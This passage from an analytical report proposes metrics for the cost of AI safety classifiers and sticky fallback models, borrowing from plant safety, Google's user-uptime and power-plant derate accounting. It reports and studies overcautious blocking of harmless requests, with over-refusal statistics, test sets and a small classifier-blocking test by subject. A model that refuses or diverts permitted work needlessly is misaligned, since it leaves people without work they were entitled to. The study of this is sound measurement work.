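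An anonymous test suggests even larger differences between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 in Claude Code in June or soon after, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

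The overall result of 36% means very little, because it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. The results by subject are more interesting, but 15 questions is a small sample, and zero blocks out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. The tester is also anonymous, so the test is best treated as a reason for someone else to repeat it with more questions. Its result for high-school biology is easy to believe, because it matches what Anthropic says it set out to do.

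Rarer interventions can be even more concentrated. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that its initially silent restriction on advanced AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of the total and sent a proportional share of traffic, the restriction would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times that share, which is plausible for AI developers, it would affect 3%, still 100 times the overall rate.

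A company can fix this by publishing the spread of intervention rates along with the average. It could report the share of users who had no interventions in a month, the share who had one in more than half of their sessions, and separate rates for the main fields of work.

### False positives and the safety margin

Some interventions are the reason for having the safeguard, so a fair account of its cost has to separate those that stopped a dangerous request from those that stopped a harmless one. Engineers use two figures for this, which are easy to confuse:

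false-positive rate = harmless requests stopped ÷ all harmless requests

false share of interventions = harmless requests stopped ÷ all requests stopped

When dangerous requests are rare, a safeguard can stop only a tiny share of harmless requests and still be wrong in nearly all of its interventions. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly stops 0.25% of harmless ones. In 10,000 requests, it stops about 25 harmless ones and the dangerous one, so about 96% of its interventions are mistakes. Such a safeguard may still be worthwhile if the dangerous request could have led to a catastrophe.

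All of this assumes that someone can tell which requests the safeguard should have stopped. That is difficult for Fable 5, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign", which it calls the safety margin. A wide margin makes dangerous requests less likely to slip through, and means that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

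Is a block inside the margin a false positive? Anthropic defines false positives in the Fable 5.1 system card as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The company deliberately blocks requests in the margin, so on a literal reading they do not count. But in its June and August posts, Anthropic called blocks of this kind false positives. The choice matters a great deal. Imagine 1,000 interventions, made up as follows:

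| Type of request | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 50 |
| Dual-use, with both helpful and harmful applications | 350 |
| Probably harmless, inside the safety margin | 500 |
| Harmless, outside the margin | 100 |

Under a literal reading of the system card, 10% of these interventions are false positives. The share rises to 60% if blocks inside the margin count. If 300 of the 350 dual-use requests also came from honest security staff and researchers, then 90% of the interventions left a person who meant no harm worse off. Under the literal reading, a company could also lower its false-positive rate by declaring a wider margin, without changing what it blocks.

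Opus 5.5 illustrates the problem. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its cybersecurity safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, with a temporarily wider margin. Any extra blocks due to the wider margin are therefore deliberate, but they are mostly mistakes under the policy because they fall on requests it would allow.

Policy changes also make intervention figures harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 could now be used to find software vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests it meant to block. Blocking a programmer's request for such a search was therefore correct under the rules in August but would have been an error in September. The change helps the programmer, but allowing more requests did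 not make the classifier more accurate.

Anthropic also reported the 60% figure as a fall in both false positives and interventions per session. The two percentages would match only if nearly all interventions were false positives, or if correct interventions fell by the same proportion. For example, if 20 of every 100 interventions had been correct and all 20 remained, a 60% fall in the total would mean that false positives fell from 80 to 20, or by 75%.

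Anthropic has published a little evidence on which classifiers err most. It charges for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output, but only in biology, distillation and advanced AI development, where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so its classifiers presumably have a higher false-positive rate. Even with a low false-positive rate in biology, the model can be almost useless to a drug designer, because Anthropic intends to divert drug design and those diversions count as correct. A usefulness figure should therefore include correct interventions on legitimate work as well as false positives.

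### Spurious trips in industrial plants

Chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic systems that shut down equipment in dangerous conditions, such as when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip, and count these separately from the system's failures to act when it should. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable spurious trip rate for each safety function. Unnecessary shutdowns lose production, and restarting a plant can be dangerous.

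Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three levels of needless action: a single component, such as a sensor, acts without cause, the whole safety system trips, or the plant shuts down. For an AI model, the equivalents would be a false alarm from one classifier, a needless fallback, and a job that fails because of that fallback. Users care mainly about the failed jobs, but logs of classifier alarms record only the first level.

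Engineers can also calculate how a design trades false alarms against missed emergencies. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency. With two independent sensors, either of which can shut down the plant, the chance of missing an emergency falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to almost 2%. With three independent sensors, two of which must agree, both chances are about 0.03%. Most of this benefit disappears if the sensors tend to fail together. Classifiers trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, so requiring two of them to agree could help much less than it would if their errors were independent.

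The comparison is weakest in deciding what counts as a real need, because nobody can check a user's intentions the way engineers can check a pressure record after a shutdown. Plants do have safety margins, however, because designers set the shutdown pressure well below the pressure at which the tank would burst. A shutdown at the set pressure is not spurious, even if the tank would have survived. By that convention, blocks inside Anthropic's safety margin are correct. The convention works in a plant because the set pressure is written down where an inspector can look it up, and because the lost production appears in the accounts whether or not the shutdown was spurious. To follow the convention, an AI company would have to publish the boundaries of its margin and report blocks inside the margin separately.

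### Test sets for over-refusal

Researchers began to measure needless refusals systematically when chatbots became popular. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

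Hand-written sets are small, and developers can train their models on them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models to generate *OR-Bench*, which has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but should be safe to answer, including about 1,000 that are especially hard for models to judge. It also has a smaller set of truly harmful prompts, to check whether a model with a low over-refusal score simply refuses very little. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

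These prompt sets are good for comparing models, or two versions of one model. They can't be used to estimate how often models refuse ordinary users, because nearly every prompt is a harmless request designed to look harmful. A model could refuse 10% of the prompts in *OR-Bench* and 0.01% of real requests.

The early test sets may also miss the safeguards that matter most in 2026. They looked for models that refused harmless requests because of a word like "kill", which current models seem to have mostly stopped doing. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests" in standard tests, but also that the company was working to reduce its classifiers' false positives. An overcautious classifier can block harmless requests that the model itself would answer. A modern test would have to send harmless requests through the finished product, with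 its classifiers, memory and files, and be repeated after every change to a classifier. The anonymous 120-question test did this on a small scale, using single questions.

### Severity and duration

An intervention rate counts every intervention equally, even with the right unit and an agreed definition of a false positive. An intervention that leaves a student with a correct answer about cell division from Opus 4.8 does almost no harm, but it counts as much as one that stops a developer's overnight job with an error and loses them a night's work.

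The rate also doesn't measure how long an intervention lasts. Suppose two users each have a 100-turn session with one fallback, and neither switches back to the main model. The weaker model gives 99 answers if the fallback comes on turn 2, but only two if it comes on turn 99.

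## Time spent on a fallback model

Timing matters so much for those two users because the fallback is sticky, meaning that once a turn triggers it, it continues into later turns of the conversation. A customer's time on the main model therefore depends on how long each switch lasts.

### How long a switch lasts

How long a conversation stays on the fallback model depends on the product. In Anthropic's chat apps, it stays on the weaker model until the conversation ends or the user switches back. For Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose tasks can run for days, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* advises people to start a new chat if they want Fable 5 again. A Claude Code session stays on the fallback until the user types a command to leave it. According to *Model configuration*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code manual, a saved session usually keeps its model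 when resumed, so a switch to the fallback on Monday afternoon presumably still applies if the user resumes the session on Tuesday morning.

The switch to the fallback model is shorter for developers on the API. If they have turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic's servers store a record of which model answered for about an hour, and send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes this record as "best-effort", so a later request may go to the main model at any time.

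A switch to a fallback model can last for a single turn, as it does when Claude Code changes models because the main one is overloaded. Anthropic's reason for making safety switches last longer is that the flagged text is still in the conversation, so the main model would predictably decline again and the customer might pay for the failed attempt. That makes sense for someone who asks ten questions in a row about one toxin, but less sense for someone who asks one such question and then spends two hours formatting tables, unless the old question would keep triggering the classifier.

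The worst case is a switch on the first request. Material in the user's project can trigger this on its own. The log then shows one intervention, but the user may never get an answer from the main model.

For the same reason, the percentage fall in the number of switches can differ greatly from the percentage fall in time spent on the fallback model. In August, Anthropic reported an 85% cut in the number of biology fallbacks. Suppose that, of every 100 fallbacks, the 85 removed had come near the end of short chats, with five minutes of use left, and the other 15 had come early in laboratory projects, with two hours left. Time on the fallback model would fall from 2,225 minutes to 1,800, or by 19%. If the 85 had come with two hours left and the other 15 with five minutes left, it would fall by 99%.

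### Finding the affected turns in a log

When the API switches models during a turn, it puts a marker in the response at the point of the switch. A later turn that goes directly to the fallback has no marker, because the main model never declined it. In the 100-turn session that switched on turn 2, a developer counting markers could find only one.

The `usage.iterations` field does record those turns. It lists every model that attempted the request, and an entry of type `fallback_message` means a fallback model ran. On a sticky turn, the list includes this entry but none for the model the developer requested. The developer should also check that the response did not end in a refusal, because the last fallback model can refuse too.

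Another weakness of markers is that their rules can change. At the launch of Fable 5, Bricken, Murag and Grace told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that a streamed answer had no marker if the classifier stepped in before any text appeared. According to the current guide, such answers start with a marker. Someone who counted markers in streamed answers across that change could have seen an apparent rise in fallbacks while the safeguards stayed the same. Bricken and colleagues recommended `usage.iterations` as the reliable check and warned against statistics based on the model a developer requested.

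Users of other companies' products may get even less notice of a switch. According to a reply in a Cursor forum thread, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, the code editor kept showing "Fable 5" after a switch to Opus 4.8, and users could find the switch only in their usage or billing records.

Refusals are also easy to miss because the API returns them with the same status code as a successful answer, so ordinary error monitoring doesn't detect them. Anthropic suggests logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, then raising an alarm if the two counts diverge. Sticky turns can make this check fail. Suppose the main model declines ten requests, and the fallback answers six of them and leaves four unanswered. If the fallback also answers four sticky turns, both counts are ten and the alarm isn't triggered.

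Outside testers already have a better tool in Inspect, a program that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains for evaluating AI models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records a sticky turn as a fallback with an empty list of handovers, and adds up all the requests that fallback models served during a task, including those from sub-agents. This total still doesn't measure the time spent on fallback models.

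### User-uptime

Google had a similar problem with its office software, and Hauer and colleagues solved it with a measure called user-uptime. After years of effort, they found that automatic test requests sent to the service could not imitate what real users did, so they treated each user's own requests as the tests.

The method labels the time between one user's consecutive requests. That time counts as uptime if the earlier request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. A gap longer than a cutoff counts as neither, because the user has probably gone away. Google set the cutoff so that 99% of gaps were shorter, which for Gmail meant 30 minutes. Using multiples of that value hardly changed the results.

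The last step adds up the times for all users:

user-uptime = Σ uptime(u) ÷ Σ (uptime(u) + downtime(u))

where Σ means a sum over every user u.

Google labelled each gap by the request before it, but could have used the request after it or split the gap in half. The three rules give nearly the same answer if the service breaks and recovers at random moments between requests, but not if a program keeps resending a failed request every second. Google chose the simplest rule, which also fits how people think, since once a document fails to save, they assume the service is down until something works.

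### Why Google stopped relying on success ratios

Before this, Gmail reported the share of requests that succeeded, which mostly reflected the experience of a small minority of users. In one Google product, 1% of active users sent 62% of all requests.

The same skew would distort an intervention rate for an AI model. If the busiest 1% of customers ran coding agents that never triggered a safeguard, while everyone else triggered one on 10% of requests, the overall rate would be 3.8%, assuming requests split as they did at Google. That is far below the rate 99% of customers would experience. If only the busiest 1% triggered safeguards, again on 10% of requests, the overall rate would be higher, at 6.2%, even though almost no customers would be affected.

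User-uptime limits the influence of heavy users because nobody can be active for more than 24 hours a day. Someone who uses the service for eight hours counts eight times as much as someone who uses it for one hour. If requests were counted instead, Google's most active users would count about 1,000 times as much as its typical users, because they sent about 1,000 times as many requests.

Programs that keep retrying after a failure can make a success ratio look too low, whereas people who give up make it look too high. One Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users had a much worse success ratio than other customers because a few of its users had connected an outside app to their mailboxes. The app couldn't handle large mailboxes and retried constantly. Its failures pulled down the customer's ratio, even though those users could read their email normally.

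Hauer and colleagues also simulated an hour in which every request from 10,000 users failed for 15 minutes, so true availability was 75%. Both measures averaged close to 75%, but user-uptime varied much less between runs. When users retried after each failure, the success ratio fell below the true value, but user-uptime did not.

Retries also inflate the number of safeguard interventions. A program that resends a refused request to the same model will usually get another refusal, so fifty attempts in one minute can produce fifty interventions even though the user has lost only a minute.

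### Three states instead of two

User-uptime needs one change before it fits AI safeguards. Google had only success and failure to deal with, and counted anything a user might notice, even a late email notification, as a failure. An answer from a fallback model fits neither label. It is better to record three states: the main model is answering, a fallback is answering, or the user is getting nothing. If M(u), F(u) and N(u) are the minutes user u spends in each, then:

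main-model share = Σ M(u) ÷ Σ (M(u) + F(u) + N(u))

The fallback share and the share with no service have the same denominator, and the three add up to 100%.

All three states can occur in one morning. In Claude Code, the first biology flag on Fable 5.1 moves a session to Opus 5. Anthropic has given Opus 5 no fallback for biology, so if its own classifiers flag a later request, that request ends in a refusal. Here is a made-up log for a toxicologist, with a 30-minute cutoff:

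| Time | Event | Minutes to next request | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Fable 5.1 answers | 10 | Main |
| 9:10 | Fable 5.1 answers | 10 | Main |
| 9:20 | Safeguard switches session, Opus 5 answers | 10 | Fallback |
| 9:30 | Opus 5 answers | 15 | Fallback |
| 9:45 | Opus 5 answers | 5 | Fallback |
| 9:50 | Refusal on Opus 5 | 10 | Nothing |
| 10:00 | New session on another subject, Fable 5.1 answers | 15 | Main |
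| 10:15 | Fable 5.1 answers | 75 | Not counted |
| 11:30 | Fable 5.1 answers | 10 | Main |
| 11:40 | Fable 5.1 answers, last request of the day | – | Not counted |

Of the toxicologist's 85 active minutes, 45 (53%) were with the main model, 30 (35%) with the fallback and 10 (12%) with no model. A count of switches would give one in ten requests. An uptime measure with only two states would give 88% if answers from the fallback, Opus 5, counted as success and 53% if they counted as failure. Combining the three shares into one number requires judging how good the fallback's answers are, so it's more honest to publish the shares before anyone makes that judgement.

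The shares also depend on factors that a refusal count doesn't measure, such as the fallback model's usage limit. If the fallback has reached that limit when the main model declines a request, the API returns the refusal. On a busy day, time on the fallback can therefore become time without a model, even though the classifiers are flagging the same requests as before.

Any developer can calculate these shares for their own traffic from logs that record a user identifier, the time, the model that answered and whether the request was refused. Only the company that provides a model has the data for all its users, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a time share for any of its models. Setting up the measure can be slow. Google took about a year to introduce it across its office software, and spent most of that time deciding which operations should count. The logs also would not show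 silent degradation if the main model itself gives the weakened answer.

### Overnight jobs

Google designed its method for people who click every few minutes. If an engineer starts a coding agent at 22:00 and checks on it at 7:00, the two requests are nine hours apart, and a 30-minute cutoff excludes the whole night from the measured time.

The obvious fix is to use the agent's own calls to the model as the tests. Suppose the agent makes one call a minute from 22:00 to 6:00, for a total of 480 calls. At 22:30 a classifier switches the session to the fallback model, and nobody is awake to switch it back. The intervention rate is one in 480, or 0.2%, but the fallback model handles 94% of the calls. The cutoff also needs to change, because an agent can spend an hour running software tests between two calls.

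Even with this fix, the method misses a worse case, in which the agent stops working for the whole night. Some users set Claude Code to ask before it changes models. If a change comes up at 22:30, an interactive session stops and waits for an answer, while a non-interactive run ends the turn with a refusal. Either way, the agent makes no more calls. The gap until morning is longer than the cutoff, so the method drops it. It counts only the half hour of work by the main model and gives a score of 100%, although the engineer lost the night.

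To catch this, the measure has to take into account that the job was unfinished. One could count the time after the job stopped as "nothing" until the job would normally have ended or its owner came back, whichever is sooner. If similar jobs take eight hours, the main-model share becomes half an hour out of eight, or about 6%. The expected length is an estimate, and an unreliable one for unusual jobs, but even a bad estimate gives a share closer to the truth than 100%.

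### Agents working in parallel

Large jobs often use several sub-agents at once, each a separate copy of the model working on one part. When a classifier flags a request from a sub-agent, only that sub-agent moves to the fallback, and the rest of the session continues on the main model. Claude Code can't ask the user a question from inside a sub-agent, so if the user has asked it to check before each switch, the flagged sub-agent fails. The main agent then has to decide how to handle the unfinished part.

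If ten agents each work for an hour, and one switches to the fallback model after 15 minutes and stays on it, they spend 45 of their 600 agent-minutes on the fallback, or 7.5%. Counting the whole session as "fallback" whenever any agent is on it would give 45 of the 60 minutes, or 75%. The 7.5% figure better measures how the work was divided, but it may understate the harm if the other nine agents were all waiting for the tenth.

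Adding up agent-minutes across customers reintroduces the problem of the busiest 1%, because a company with a thousand agents would outweigh a thousand people with one each. Dividing each minute of a user's time among the agents running during it avoids this. The hour above then adds 60 minutes to the total, including 4.5 on the fallback model, however many agents ran.

### People who give up after a block

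Google had a good reason to exclude long gaps between requests. A person whose request fails tends to retry until it works and then leave, so the last request before a holiday is usually a success. Counting the holiday as uptime would therefore overstate the service's availability.

With safeguards, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Retrying a blocked request seldom works, so the last request many people make before leaving will be the blocked one. If someone works with the main model for 20 minutes, meets a block and closes the window, the method discards everything after the block and counts 20 good minutes out of 20.

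A fixed penalty is one way to deal with this. If each abandoned block counted as 30 minutes of "nothing", the same visit would score 20 out of 50, or 40%. But the penalty is arbitrary, and some of the people who abandoned a block were about to leave anyway.

A company can get a fairer estimate by comparing how often people leave after a block and after an ordinary answer. If 30% leave after a block and 10% after an answer, roughly 20 of every 100 blocks caused someone to leave, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. That figure belongs next to the three shares because they can't include the time these people would have spent, however the gaps are labelled.

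### The worst hour and the worst day

A monthly share can still hide how the bad minutes were arranged. Hauer and colleagues dealt with this by calculating user-uptime for every possible window of a given length within the month, such as every hour, and keeping only the lowest result. They then repeated this for other lengths, from one minute up to the whole period:

worst(w) = lowest availability in any window of length w

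The results form a curve when plotted against window length, and the curve generally rises as the windows get longer. The worst hour is always at least as bad as the worst day, because a day's 24 hours can't all be better than the day as a whole. In one of Google's examples, availability was 99.991% over a quarter and 92% in the worst window of any length. The curve bent sharply upwards at about two hours, from which the engineers inferred that the worst episode had lasted about that long.

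Google Drive and the chat service Hangouts show why this is useful. Both had 99.972% availability in the same month, on a scale Google adjusted to keep its real figures private. The curve for Hangouts had a clear bend at four hours, which indicates a single bad episode. Drive's curve had no such bend because Drive had short interruptions all month. The Hangouts team could expect higher availability in any month without such an episode, but Drive's interruptions would continue until someone fixed the underlying cause.

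Two imaginary users of an AI model can differ in the same way. Both work 160 hours in a month and spend eight of them, or 5%, on a fallback. One gets a minute of fallback in every 20 minutes of work. The other spends one entire eight-hour day on it. Counting only working time, the lowest main-model shares are:

| Window length | One minute in every 20 | One whole day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% |
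| 20 minutes | 95% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 95% | 0% |
| 160 hours | 95% | 95% |

Sticky fallback tends to produce the second pattern, since it joins what might have been scattered interruptions into one long stretch.

Google's version pools all users before finding the worst window, which suits a server failure that affects many people at once. Safeguards, however, interrupt people depending on what each of them is working on. A pooled curve would reveal a badly adjusted classifier on the day the company installed it, or a suspension like the one in June 2026, but one toxicologist's lost day would not show up among millions of unaffected users. To measure the effect of safeguards, a company should find each user's worst hour and worst day separately, then publish the distribution of those results. Windows of a minute or less are not useful here, because anyone with a single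 fallback scores zero.

### Machines that hand control back

Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a design similar to a fallback model, called a Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that hasn't been fully verified runs the machine, a monitor checks for danger, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of such designs, gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

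*SOTER* (2018), a study of software for safe drones, reports both the number of takeovers and the share of time each type of controller was in charge. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, roughly once an hour. The advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time, so the safe ones flew the drone for at most about 4.2 hours in total, or an average of no more than 2.3 minutes per takeover. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the safe controller started too late.

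The advanced controller's share of flight time was high because the designers wrote a rule that returns control to it once the drone is far enough from any obstacle. The rule is stricter after a low-battery handover, when the drone must be at least 85% charged. More cautious rules reduce the share. If the monitor checks less often, it must hand over further from obstacles, so the slow controller flies more of the route.

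Even a low share of time on the fallback controller is a poor guide to how much the safeguard slows the machine. On one short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the unsafe controller alone, 14 seconds with the combined system (40% longer) and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone.

Robotics researchers are still refining when a system should return to its main controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that switches back once it is slightly inside a region where the designers have proved that switching is safe, with no fixed waiting time. The margin keeps the robot from switching rapidly back and forth.

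Sticky fallback has no comparable test of recovery. On the API it ends after about an hour, and in the apps it ends when the user intervenes or the conversation is over. There are reasons for caution that don't apply to drones. Flagged text stays in the conversation, whereas a drone leaves the obstacle behind, and a person with bad intentions could treat every return to the main model as another attempt. But a company could measure how much of the fallback time is avoidable by running the main model's classifiers on a sample of sticky turns, without changing the answers, and counting how many would have passed. If the classifiers would still have stopped nearly all of them, stickiness reduces usefulness very little. If half would have passed, the hour-long fallback on the API and the open-ended one in the apps cause a good part of the loss.

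## How much worse the fallback is

Converting hours on a fallback model into lost usefulness requires an estimate of how much worse the fallback is, because a user loses a lot in an hour if the fallback can't do the job and nothing if it does the job equally well. Power-plant operators have a standard way to handle a similar problem, which arises when a plant can run but can't reach full power.

### Partial loss at a power plant

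Power plant operators call a period of reduced capacity a derate. According to *Derate Event Reporting* (2025), training material from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), derates happen more than twice as often as full outages, because plants have spare equipment that keeps them running at lower power. A record of only full outages would therefore miss most incidents.

NERC's *2023 GADS Data Reporting Instructions* (2023) gives a rule for converting derates into equivalent hours of full outage:

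equivalent lost hours = hours of derate × capacity lost ÷ maximum capacity

Suppose a fault limits a 600 MW unit to 200 MW for 32 hours. The unit has lost 400 MW of capacity, so the derate is equivalent to 32 × 400 ÷ 600 = 21.33 hours of full outage.

The equivalent availability factor combines partial and full outages:

equivalent availability = (available hours − equivalent lost hours) ÷ hours in the period

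Available hours include time when the unit is running at reduced power or is idle but ready to run. If the same unit also broke down completely for 24 hours in a 720-hour month, it was available for 696 hours, and its equivalent availability was (696 − 21.33) ÷ 720, or 93.7%. Without subtracting the 21.33 hours for the derate, it would be 96.7%. NERC also subtracts seasonal losses of capacity, which are zero in this example.

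### Losses when the power is needed

Equivalent availability is the same whether a unit fails on the hottest afternoon of the year or on a night when nobody needs it. Grid operators therefore also use a demand-weighted figure, the equivalent forced outage rate on demand (EFORd), where "forced" means caused by a fault rather than planned maintenance.

EFORd = (outage hours in demand + equivalent lost hours in demand) ÷ (running hours + outage hours in demand)

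Suppose the 600 MW unit ran for 360 hours that month. Its EFORd was (24 + 21.33) ÷ (360 + 24), or 11.8%, if the breakdown and the derate both came when the grid needed the unit, and zero if both came when it didn't. Its equivalent availability was 93.7% in both cases.

If a plant has no record of when the grid needed it, engineers estimate the share of outage hours that were in demand:

f = (1/r + 1/T) ÷ (1/r + 1/T + 1/D)

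Here r, T and D are the average lengths of an outage, an idle period and a run. For a unit with outages of 20 hours, idle periods of 40 hours and runs of 10 hours, f is 0.43, so 100 hours of outage count as 43 hours.

A demand-weighted rate can still hide poor availability in one season. ISO New England's *Conforming Changes to Equivalent Forced Outage Rate on Demand (EFORd) Calculations* (2025), a memo from a regional grid operator, gives the example of a generator that is unavailable 10% of the time when called on in summer and 50% in winter. Its annual rate is 27%, which is too high for summer and too low for winter. The rate is below the simple average of 30% because the operator calls on the generator more often in summer. ISO New England plans to calculate separate rates for the two seasons. It found that the average across its generators differed little between seasons, though the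 rates of some individual generators differed a good deal.

An even narrower measure covers only the hours when a shortage is most likely. IEEE's *Definitions for Use in Reporting Electric Generating Unit Reliability, Availability, and Productivity* (2023), the engineering standard behind NERC's formulas, calls these hours the critical period. Logan, Beasom and colleagues (2026) describe critical-period measures as part of the standard's latest revision.

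AI companies could borrow this idea. During an epidemic or a large cyberattack, more people have urgent, legitimate questions on the subjects that safeguards are most likely to flag. Measuring the fallback rate for hospital laboratories or security teams during those weeks would show a loss that an annual average could hide.

### Applying the rule to a fallback model

For an AI model, the rule becomes:

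equivalent lost hours = hours on the fallback × (1 − relative value)

The relative value is 1 if the fallback is as useful as the main model and 0 if it is useless. Time without any model counts fully as lost. The toxicologist in the previous section had 85 active minutes, including 30 on the fallback and 10 with no model. If the fallback's relative value was 0.8, the toxicologist lost 6 + 10 = 16 minutes, for an equivalent availability of 81%. If it was 0.2, the loss was 34 minutes and the equivalent availability was 60%.

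Benchmarks give very different relative values for the same fallback. Opus 4.8 scored 94% as high as Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 69% as high as Fable 5 on Mercor's software engineering test in June. Using Opus 4.8 for 100 hours therefore loses the equivalent of 6 hours on the stronger model by the first ratio and 31 by the second.

The power-plant rule assumes that capacity is a single number, that losses can be added together, and that a unit of capacity is worth the same whatever people use it for. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI models than for power plants.

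### Capacity as a single number

An AI model's usefulness depends on accuracy, speed and the length of job it can handle, among other things, so no single number fully measures how much worse a fallback is. For example, a fallback can be worse at long jobs but faster at short ones.

It is also hard to decide what counts as zero usefulness. Suppose the main model completes 88% of tasks and the fallback completes 83%. Measured against having no AI model, the fallback's relative value is 83 ÷ 88, or 0.94. But if a free model would complete 70%, the main model adds 18 percentage points and the fallback adds 13, so the fallback's relative value is 13 ÷ 18, or 0.72. A customer deciding whether the main model is worth its price would probably care more about the second figure.

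A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer saves an engineer an hour and a wrong one wastes an hour. A main model that is right 90% of the time saves 0.8 hours per question on average, and a fallback that is right 80% of the time saves 0.6. The fallback's relative value is 0.75, which is lower than the ratio of the two accuracies, 0.89. A fallback that was right less than half the time would have a negative relative value. By contrast, a power plant's available capacity can't fall below zero, and NERC treats a negative figure as a sign of bad data.

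### Adding losses together

NERC normally adds simultaneous derates. If a boiler leak reduces a unit's capacity by 10 MW and a faulty fuel gun reduces it by another 20 MW, the unit is down 30 MW until one of them is fixed. But a unit that has already lost 50 MW to a failed part may lose nothing more from the leak. In that case, NERC's software counts only the larger loss if someone has marked it as "dominant".

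Losses from different safeguards overlap, so adding them overstates the total. If a fallback produces 80% as much useful work as the main model and approval prompts halve the pace of work, the user gets 40% of the original usefulness (0.8 × 0.5). That is a 60% loss, while adding the two separate losses would give 70%. If another safeguard then refuses the request, the loss is 100% regardless of the other two.

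Adding losses fails more seriously for long jobs, where each step depends on the one before. Suppose the main model gets each step right 99% of the time and the fallback 95%, and one mistake ruins the job:

| Steps in the job | Main model succeeds | Fallback succeeds | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.13 |

Measuring the fallback model's relative value on single questions would greatly understate the loss on a 50-step job, where errors can compound. Agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the real loss should be smaller than simple compounding implies, but the weaker model may also be worse at fixing them.

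Some power plants use the waste heat from gas turbines to drive a steam turbine. If one of four gas turbines stops, the steam turbine loses a quarter of its steam, and NERC requires the plant to report the steam turbine's reduced capacity separately. An AI company could likewise record the delay to other agents when a fallback makes one agent's work late or wrong.

The total loss across customers depends on how much each customer counts. NERC has formulas that give a 50 MW gas turbine and a 1,000 MW nuclear unit equal influence, and others that give the nuclear unit 20 times as much. The weighted formulas are better for estimating a fleet's total output, and the unweighted ones are useful for comparing the equipment's reliability. If an AI company weighted losses by what customers pay, a small laboratory that lost nearly everything would hardly affect the total.

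### One value for every task

The last premise is the most problematic, because how well a fallback compares with the main model can vary widely between requests. Suppose it does 90% of a company's tasks as well as the main model and can't do the other 10% at all. If all tasks are equally long and valuable, its average relative value is 0.9, so the rule gives a loss of 10 equivalent hours for every 100 on the fallback. But the company would lose all 100 if the safeguards diverted only tasks the fallback can't do, and none if they diverted only tasks it can.

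Safeguards don't pick tasks at random, so the relative value has to come from the work they actually divert. A better version of the rule keeps types of work separate:

equivalent lost hours = Σ hours on the fallback(k) × (1 − relative value(k))

where k is a type of work, such as school biology or drug design. For 80 hours of school biology with a relative value of 1 and 20 hours of drug design with a relative value of 0.3, the loss is 14 hours, all of it in drug design.

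If a student asks about cell division and the fallback explains it correctly, switching to the fallback doesn't reduce usefulness, because the student didn't need the main model's extra ability. Similarly, some coal power units have eight mills for grinding coal but need only six for full power, so losing one mill isn't a derate (a reduction in the power the unit can produce).

NERC bases derates on how much power a unit can produce, not on how much the grid needs from it. A capability figure that followed the same rule would count two hours of formatting tables on a fallback as a loss, because the main model's full ability was unavailable. A demand-weighted figure would count those hours as a loss only to the extent that the main model would have formatted the tables better or faster. The demand-weighted figure is closer to the usefulness cost, though the capability figure is useful to someone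 buying access to a powerful model in case they need it.

### Estimating the relative value

The most informative method is paired replay, which means running the same tasks on both models and comparing the results task by task. Here are invented results for 1,000 tasks:

| | Fallback succeeds | Fallback fails |
|---|---|---|
| Main model succeeds | 700 | 150 |
| Main model fails | 50 | 100 |

The main model completes 850 tasks and the fallback 750, so the fallback's relative value is 0.88. The table also identifies the 150 tasks that only the main model completed, which can be checked for a pattern, such as a concentration in chemistry. Pairing also reduces the margin of error on the 10-point difference to about 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 if each model had done a separate random set of 1,000 tasks.

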